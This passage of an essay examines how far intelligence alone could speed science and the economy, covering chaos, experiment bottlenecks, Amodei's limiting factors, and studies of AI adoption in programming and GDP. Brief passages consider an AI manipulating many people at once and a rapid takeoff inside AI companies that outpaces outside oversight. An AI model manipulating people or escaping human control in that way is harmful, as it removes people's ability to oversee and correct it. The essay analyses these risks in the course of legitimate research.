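Weather forecasts improve with better observations as well as with better models. DeepMind's newer system, *WeatherNext 3*, uses the latest satellite images and is trained on weather station readings. It predicts rain and snow significantly better than earlier global models. An AI could help decide where to put more instruments, but someone would still have to build and install them.

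### Acting without a forecast

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate. This might protect an individual from precise long-term control. It would be less of an obstacle to an AI that could try to manipulate many people and needed to succeed with only a few, just as an insurer can set its prices profitably without knowing which houses will burn down. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its details are not, though in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

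*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos proves too much, because people can't predict chaotic systems either and still make plans and carry them out. People often control systems they can't predict. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A pinball player can trap the ball on a flipper and aim again, so the uncertainty from earlier bounces no longer matters. In an online discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one reader added that only a fool gets into situations that demand genius when he could have avoided them. Another, discussing *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, said that an AI asked to solve a problem would make plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

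Chaos prevents a superintelligence from predicting the weather on a given day next year, but not from designing a building that can withstand it. How much this matters depends on whether people have already found most of the regularities that make planning possible. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, there is no reason to assume that they have. It seems unlikely, since science is still making progress.

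### Waiting for data

Pinker's better argument is that thinking cannot replace observation. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data "at a rate set by the world", as he put it in 2022, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by as much. He also told Aaronson that nobody will cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures, because no such dataset exists. In the 2026 letter that Alexander answered, Pinker again said that people and machines can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

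This is true, but we can't infer from it how much faster science could go, because the same question can take very different amounts of time to answer. Suppose one of 1,000 proteins causes a disease. Each test takes a month and shows whether that protein is in a group the researchers choose.

| Method | Tests needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test one protein at a time | Up to 999 | Up to 83 years |
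| Test half of the remaining proteins each month | 10 | 10 months |
| Test ten well-chosen groups at once | 10 | 1 month |

To choose the ten groups, the researchers number the proteins in binary, with ten digits each. The first group contains every protein whose first digit is 1, the second every protein whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results then give the ten digits of the responsible protein's number.

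Choosing experiments better and running them in parallel has cut the time from decades to a month, but these methods can't shorten it further. A yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of candidates on average, so even a superintelligence would need about ten tests if it knew nothing else about the proteins. It also couldn't get the results in less than a month without inventing a faster test. In real research, results contain errors, and one discovery often determines which experiment is worth doing next. Experiments that depend on earlier results have to be done in order, so extra laboratories don't speed them up.

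Simulation can replace some experiments. Engineers know the physics of air well enough to test many aircraft wings on a computer before they put one in a wind tunnel. Biologists often don't know the relevant rules, and a simulation of the body can't reveal a side effect that depends on biology nobody has discovered. AlphaFold saves biologists new experiments, but it learned to predict protein structures from more than 100,000 that laboratories had worked out over several decades.

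### How much one can infer from little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much a mind could learn from the data it already has. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, humanity has become far more intelligent on average when beings outside our universe begin sending it coded pictures through changes in the stars. The senders think so slowly that people have years to study each picture. The humans work out the physics of the senders' world and eventually outwit them. In Yudkowsky's analogy, the humans represent an AI, and the senders represent us. He claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame of a falling apple.

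Picking out one theory from a billion takes only 30 bits, and a single uncompressed image with a million pixels contains about 24 million, but few of those bits bear on gravity. For a falling apple, Einstein's theory differs from Newton's by about one part in a billion or less, whereas the camera can detect differences of perhaps one part in a thousand. Both theories therefore predict the same three pictures, and so do countless others. Yudkowsky claims only that the reasoner would consider relativity, not that it would know relativity was true. Like AIXI, his ideal reasoner could not run on any actual computer.

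The history of physics supports him more than the apple does. Mateus Araújo, a reader of Aaronson's blog, pointed out that the theories behind special relativity were in place by 1862, so a superintelligence could have discovered it 43 years before Einstein. The first evidence for general relativity also came early. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly more than Newton's theory allowed, but physicists lacked the theory that explained the difference until Einstein did so 56 years later, in 1915. Most of them accepted his theory only after astronomers had measured the bending of starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919, and greater intelligence could not have made that eclipse happen sooner.

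Today's scientific literature may contain many such clues, and an AI that could read all of it might find them quickly. It is hard to know how many there are in any given field before someone looks.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a useful way to think about these limits in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, task by task. He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system:

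| Limiting factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals take time to grow |
| Need for data | Particle physicists lack results that would decide between their theories |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead |
| Constraints from people | Laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change habits |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

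Amodei expects some of these factors to matter less over time, because an intelligent system can work around them. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. Physicists could build a larger accelerator, and governments could run trials with less bureaucracy. But nobody can work around physical laws.

Dario Amodei estimated that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He counts those 5 to 10 years from when there are millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, not from today.

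Amodei's figures imply a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's formula, at most a tenth of the work could then stay at its old speed, unless AI made some of it unnecessary. Amodei thinks such a speed-up is plausible because a few breakthroughs drive much of the progress in biology, and the same researchers often make several of them. This suggests that progress is limited more by talent than by data. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took some 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

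He was very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, but open to the idea of 1,000 years' worth in five to ten years. The protein example shows how both could be true. Running more experiments at once increases what scientists learn in each round, but each round still takes as long as before.

Amodei's estimate is a judgement, not a calculation, and he runs a company that sells AI. Medicine is the hardest part to fit into five to ten years. The three phases of human trials take from two to more than six years, which leaves time for only a few rounds in sequence, and perhaps only one. New treatments would have to work almost at the first attempt, or the trials would have to get shorter. Amodei thinks trials could get shorter, since many are slow only because the drug barely works and its effect is hard to detect. But a trial that looks for harm after five years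 of use still takes five years. His estimate is more convincing for laboratory discoveries than for treatments available to patients.

### Mathematics and the laboratory in 2026

AI's results in 2026 fit this account well. Mathematics, which needs no laboratory, moved fastest. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, which adds up to about a hundred years of continuous work. The agents could work in parallel, and a computer could check the proof. The 88 hours don't include the earlier mathematics the agents relied on. They may also leave out some recent ideas, since the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

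Protein designs took longer to check. In November, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News. Neither the models nor their developers could predict which designs would succeed, so someone had to make and test the proteins.

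A success rate of 11% can be useful if a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design had an independent 11% chance, a single round of 26 tests would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that bound to its target. But binding is only an early step towards a medicine, and the later steps are slower and harder to run in parallel.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the movement of air. OpenAI's proof that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force settled a famous question in mathematics. It did not help forecasters predict the weather further ahead, because they lack accurate enough measurements of the atmosphere, which a proof cannot provide.

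### Far ahead but still limited

These limits also apply to people, who have to search, measure and wait, usually with fewer shortcuts and less time to think than machines have. A superintelligence could therefore be far more capable than any human without being close to omnipotent. For example, neither DeepMind's hurricane model nor the forecasters it outperforms can predict where a storm will be in a month.

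The size of a superintelligence's lead over people would depend on the task. Heninger and Johnson point out that there is little room to improve on human ability when a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody can do it well. AI Impacts adds that if people, perhaps with the help of narrower AI, were already close to the best possible performance on many important skills, a superintelligence might not have much of an advantage over them. Mathematics turned out to have a lot of room for improvement on human ability. In medicine, an AI might be far better than any human at choosing which drug to test but still have to wait just as long for the patients' results.

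## How fast capability becomes economic and social change

Experiments and clinical trials slow science, but much of the economy runs on office work that needs no laboratory. A law firm could in principle start using a better AI the day it came out. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to take decades to transform this kind of work, because a new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes what people do.

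### From invention to reorganised work

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" to mean developing new AI methods, "innovation" to mean developing products based on them, and "adoption" to mean deciding to use those products. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* add a final stage, in which organisations and laws adapt.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
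|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much the product helps | Unreliable results, and the last steps to a finished product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tool, and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

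A model can do well on a benchmark long before anyone can build a dependable product with it. Language models passed the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. Products also have to be more reliable than tests require. If an AI gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time and nobody corrects it, it will finish the job without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%.

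People also start using a tool well before they use it much. Narayanan cites figures showing that about 40% of American adults used generative AI when it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each of those hours about 25% more productive. The figures predate the current generation of AI agents.

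Adaptation is harder to predict. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training as radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, although Narayanan knows of no specific ability at which radiologists outperform AI. He suspects a job is more than a bundle of separate tasks.

Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan thinks developers have already extracted most of what AI can learn from text on the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they needed experience on real roads, and a company can gather that experience only as fast as people let its cars drive.

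### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan's analogy for the last stage is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of it in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to pass half.

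In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft down to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant redesigning the factory, and owners were reluctant to scrap buildings that still worked. Productivity growth in manufacturing didn't jump until the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to electric motors.

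Some of these delays don't apply to AI. Electricity needed power stations, cables and new buildings, but a company can buy access to an AI model over its existing internet connection. The organisational delay is more likely to recur. An office that uses AI to write the same reports faster, for the same meetings, is like a factory that switched to electricity but kept its shafts and belts.

### The economics of weak links

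Even when people adopt an important technology, the economy may not grow much faster. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises an article published that year by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Electrification, antibiotics and computers did not change that rate. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but people's productivity has risen far less.

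Jones's explanation is that most production consists of tasks that need one another, so the slow ones become bottlenecks, which economists call weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a formula that, for two groups of tasks, one of which AI speeds up, gives

output compared with before = [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *P*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Here *s* is the share of GDP that goes to the tasks AI speeds up, *P* is how many times more productive those tasks become, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, now between tasks rather than between compute and labour. When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's, but with shares of cost instead of time.

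As an example, suppose AI speeds up all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Jones and Tonetti assume that this work accounts for a third of GDP. If everything else stays the same, GDP rises as follows:

| Productivity of cognitive work | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 10 times | 19% | 43% | 80% | 115% |
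| Unlimited | 19% | 50% | 238% | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. At that value, even unlimited free cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth, and nearly all of that gain would come from the first tenfold improvement. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 1%.

These figures depend on office workers doing nothing useful after AI replaces them. Suppose instead that they all moved into the jobs AI couldn't do, which account for another third of GDP, and were as productive as the people already there. By the same formula, GDP would rise by 48%. That is still a one-off gain, and retraining lawyers as electricians would take years.

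Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace of recent decades, growth accelerates very slowly and reaches only 2.5% a year in 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant.

The historical data behind this forecast are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks companies had automated in each period, a step they call a "heroic measurement". They concluded that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that figure drops to 0.1 percentage points.

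### Growth when AI replaces workers entirely

In the same model, long-run growth depends on the last few tasks that people still do. If people always have to do 5% of all tasks, such as running a kindergarten or looking after a confused patient at night, automating the other 95% makes output about 3.6 times as large. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

The result is completely different if AI and robots can do everything. Machines can then build more machines without waiting for workers. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests a fifth of its output and that a twentieth of its machines and buildings wear out each year, which gives

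growth of the capital stock = 0.2 × output per unit of capital − 0.05.

At their starting figure of 0.4 units of output per unit of capital, the capital stock grows by 3% a year. In today's economy it can't grow much faster than that for long, because extra machines add less and less output when there are no extra people to work with them. In a fully automated economy this limit disappears, and better technology keeps raising the output of each machine. At 0.8 units, the stock grows by 11% a year, and at 1.6 by 27%.

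Jones and Tonetti also simulate a faster future, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. With full automation, income becomes infinite before 2060, so the model must stop applying at some earlier point.

Others expect the change sooner. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models an economy in which AI "digital workers" take over a growing share of tasks and part of the extra output pays for more chips and AI research. It includes the cost of expanding quickly and, optionally, a resource in fixed supply, such as land. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* argues that automating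 new tasks quickly enough can offset the drag from weak links. But if the feedback is only just strong enough for growth to explode, the acceleration may take many decades.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey makes two good criticisms of the Jones–Tonetti model. The model assumes that new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would gain most from working on the bottlenecks. It also has no AI workers whose number can grow separately from the human population. Coey grants that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

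This disagreement depends mainly on robots. A company can take seconds to copy an AI that does office work, but factories have to build each robot, and many tasks require one that can cope with an untidy building or a frightened child. Very capable AI might design such robots quickly, but until factories have made enough of them, the weak-links formula describes the economy better than the full-automation formula.

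### From writing code to software that people use

Programming is a good test of the weak-link theory because AI has advanced furthest there and much of the work leaves a record. Programmers save changes in bundles called commits. They propose adding these to a shared project in a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews. The finished version goes out to users as a release.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and manage code. They compared each developer's activity before and after adopting AI tools with that of a similarly active developer a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work independently.

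| Measure of activity | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, close to the value Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

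Demirer and colleagues also collected data on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in the first three, though only mildly at Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. A larger share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience. These apps may have been poor, or people may not have had time to find them.

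These results probably understate AI's effect somewhat. The study counts a release with ten new features the same as one with a single correction, so it would miss any increase in how much programmers put into each release. It also leaves out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. An earlier study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, but raised the volume of code that programmers contributed online by only 3.6%.

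*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company that tried to speed up the whole process. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of completed pull requests within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of the tools. The study analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

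Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Very little changed when the order came. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising for those who used it more. The heaviest users produced about three times as much, while light users gained nothing. He et al. attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to AI, based on comparing developers who used it with those who didn't in the same month. The true effect could be as high as 2.09-fold, because AI may also have helped everyone at once, which this comparison would miss. The gain was 44% in newer projects but only about 12% in those begun before 2022, too small to distinguish from chance.

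Reviewing then became the bottleneck. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The company responded mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

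This is direct evidence that AI can relieve a bottleneck that AI created. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But problems such as code that nobody fully understands could take years to appear, and He and colleagues did not measure whether customers got better products. The researchers regard the gains as an upper bound for typical companies, since few are as keen on AI or spend as freely on it. Even at this company, one measure of output took ten months to double.

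### AI's effect on the economy so far

In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated AI's effect on the American economy in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He used the Federal Reserve's main model to simulate the economy without the construction of data centres, and found that this construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. When he included the rise in share prices that came with the boom, he estimated that GDP was about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

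These figures measure spending, not what AI can do. A data centre adds to GDP while people build it, even if nobody ever uses it. Furman excluded any productivity gains from AI, and he calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". He cautions that his results come from a single model.

Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on productivity growth appeared small so far, and that a recent improvement probably had causes that predated generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* concludes that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for temporary factors, such as how intensively companies use their existing workers and equipment.

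Furman is more optimistic about the next few years. At a seminar reported by Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), he predicted that labour productivity growth would rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley expect. Over ten years, an extra percentage point would make output per hour about 10% higher than otherwise. He thinks most companies have not yet used AI on a large scale, and that perhaps 10% have worked out how to gain a lot from it. Some of the others are less productive for now because they pay people to experiment with AI before it produces results. He said companies would still have much to gain from existing models even if the models never improved again.

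### Reasons to expect faster change

People have taken up AI quickly. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, more than 70% of developers said they used it daily. Carollo and colleagues report that use is growing rapidly among consumers and companies, although most companies use AI only lightly or not at all. Companies that make AI models have grown so fast that they now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

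Revenue is better evidence than the number of users, since customers who keep paying presumably expect the product to be worth at least its price. But software is only about 2% of GDP. If AI companies earned a tenth of the industry's income, that would be about 0.2% of GDP, so they can grow very fast without much effect on GDP. Customers may also gain far more than they pay.

AI might also speed up its own adoption. A company that installed electric motors still needed engineers to redesign the factory, but a capable AI could help redesign the office. It could connect old computer systems, train staff and check its own work, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. Companies would then spend less time learning to use the technology. AI would do less to shorten delays that people want, such as those caused by a patient's right to see a doctor or a regulator's demand for evidence.

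In an essay of November 2026, Dan Williams discusses how much such doubts should count. He starts from the principle that crazy things rarely happen, so anyone who predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history needs very strong evidence. American growth since 1870 supports this caution. The longer record supports it less, because incomes barely grew for most of human history before the Industrial Revolution, and growth then rose to an unprecedented level.

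The economic evidence fits Williams's view that sceptics have a better case about the speed and scale of AI's effects than about their direction. Weak links and slow adoption explain why large gains in capability have had little effect on GDP so far, but under both explanations the effect could still become very large once companies reorganise and machines take over more of the remaining tasks.

### A takeoff inside a few companies

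AI companies can skip most of the steps between invention and reorganised work because they both build and use the tools. A better model can start helping with research as soon as it works, so capability can accelerate well before the economy does. These companies also have many of the features associated with large gains in He and colleagues' study, including heavy users and plenty of new code. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Furman could find only debatable signs of AI in national productivity.

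An AI company has weak links of its own, such as a limited supply of chips and the need for good judgement about what to try. Narayanan's point about learning by doing may matter too, but it would affect some skills more than others. A company that does AI research all day has plenty of experience of that work for an AI to learn from, but much less of running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. An AI trained there might surpass every human AI researcher and still fall short of superintelligence, at least until it had worked in the outside world.

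Slow adoption could also limit a takeoff by reducing the money available for it. Investors pay for chips because they expect companies to buy AI services. If those companies took ten years to make good use of AI, investors might stop paying long before then. This would hold back a takeoff that needed several more years of ever-larger data centres, but not one that took a few months on chips an AI company already had.

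In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the speed of development matters less than it seems, even if AI improves itself. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, they say, so society can still control what happens at that stage. This is a good argument about benefits, since a factory design produces nothing until someone builds the factory. It is weaker for risks, because a company that lets an AI run its research has already deployed it in one important sense, before any outside customer uses it.

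Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the gains from AI but may speed up the harm. If a payment system depends on ten programs, making it much better might require improving all ten, but an attacker can stop it by breaking one. Jones gives the example of a criminal using an AI with superhuman programming ability to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Neither attack would have to wait for ordinary companies to reorganise their work.

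How much these delays matter therefore depends mainly on how long the takeoff lasts. Over ten years, governments and companies would see many of the effects of weaker systems and could respond to them. If the step to superintelligence took six months, it would be over before even the company that He and colleagues studied, moving at its 2025 and 2026 pace, had doubled its code output with the first of the new models.
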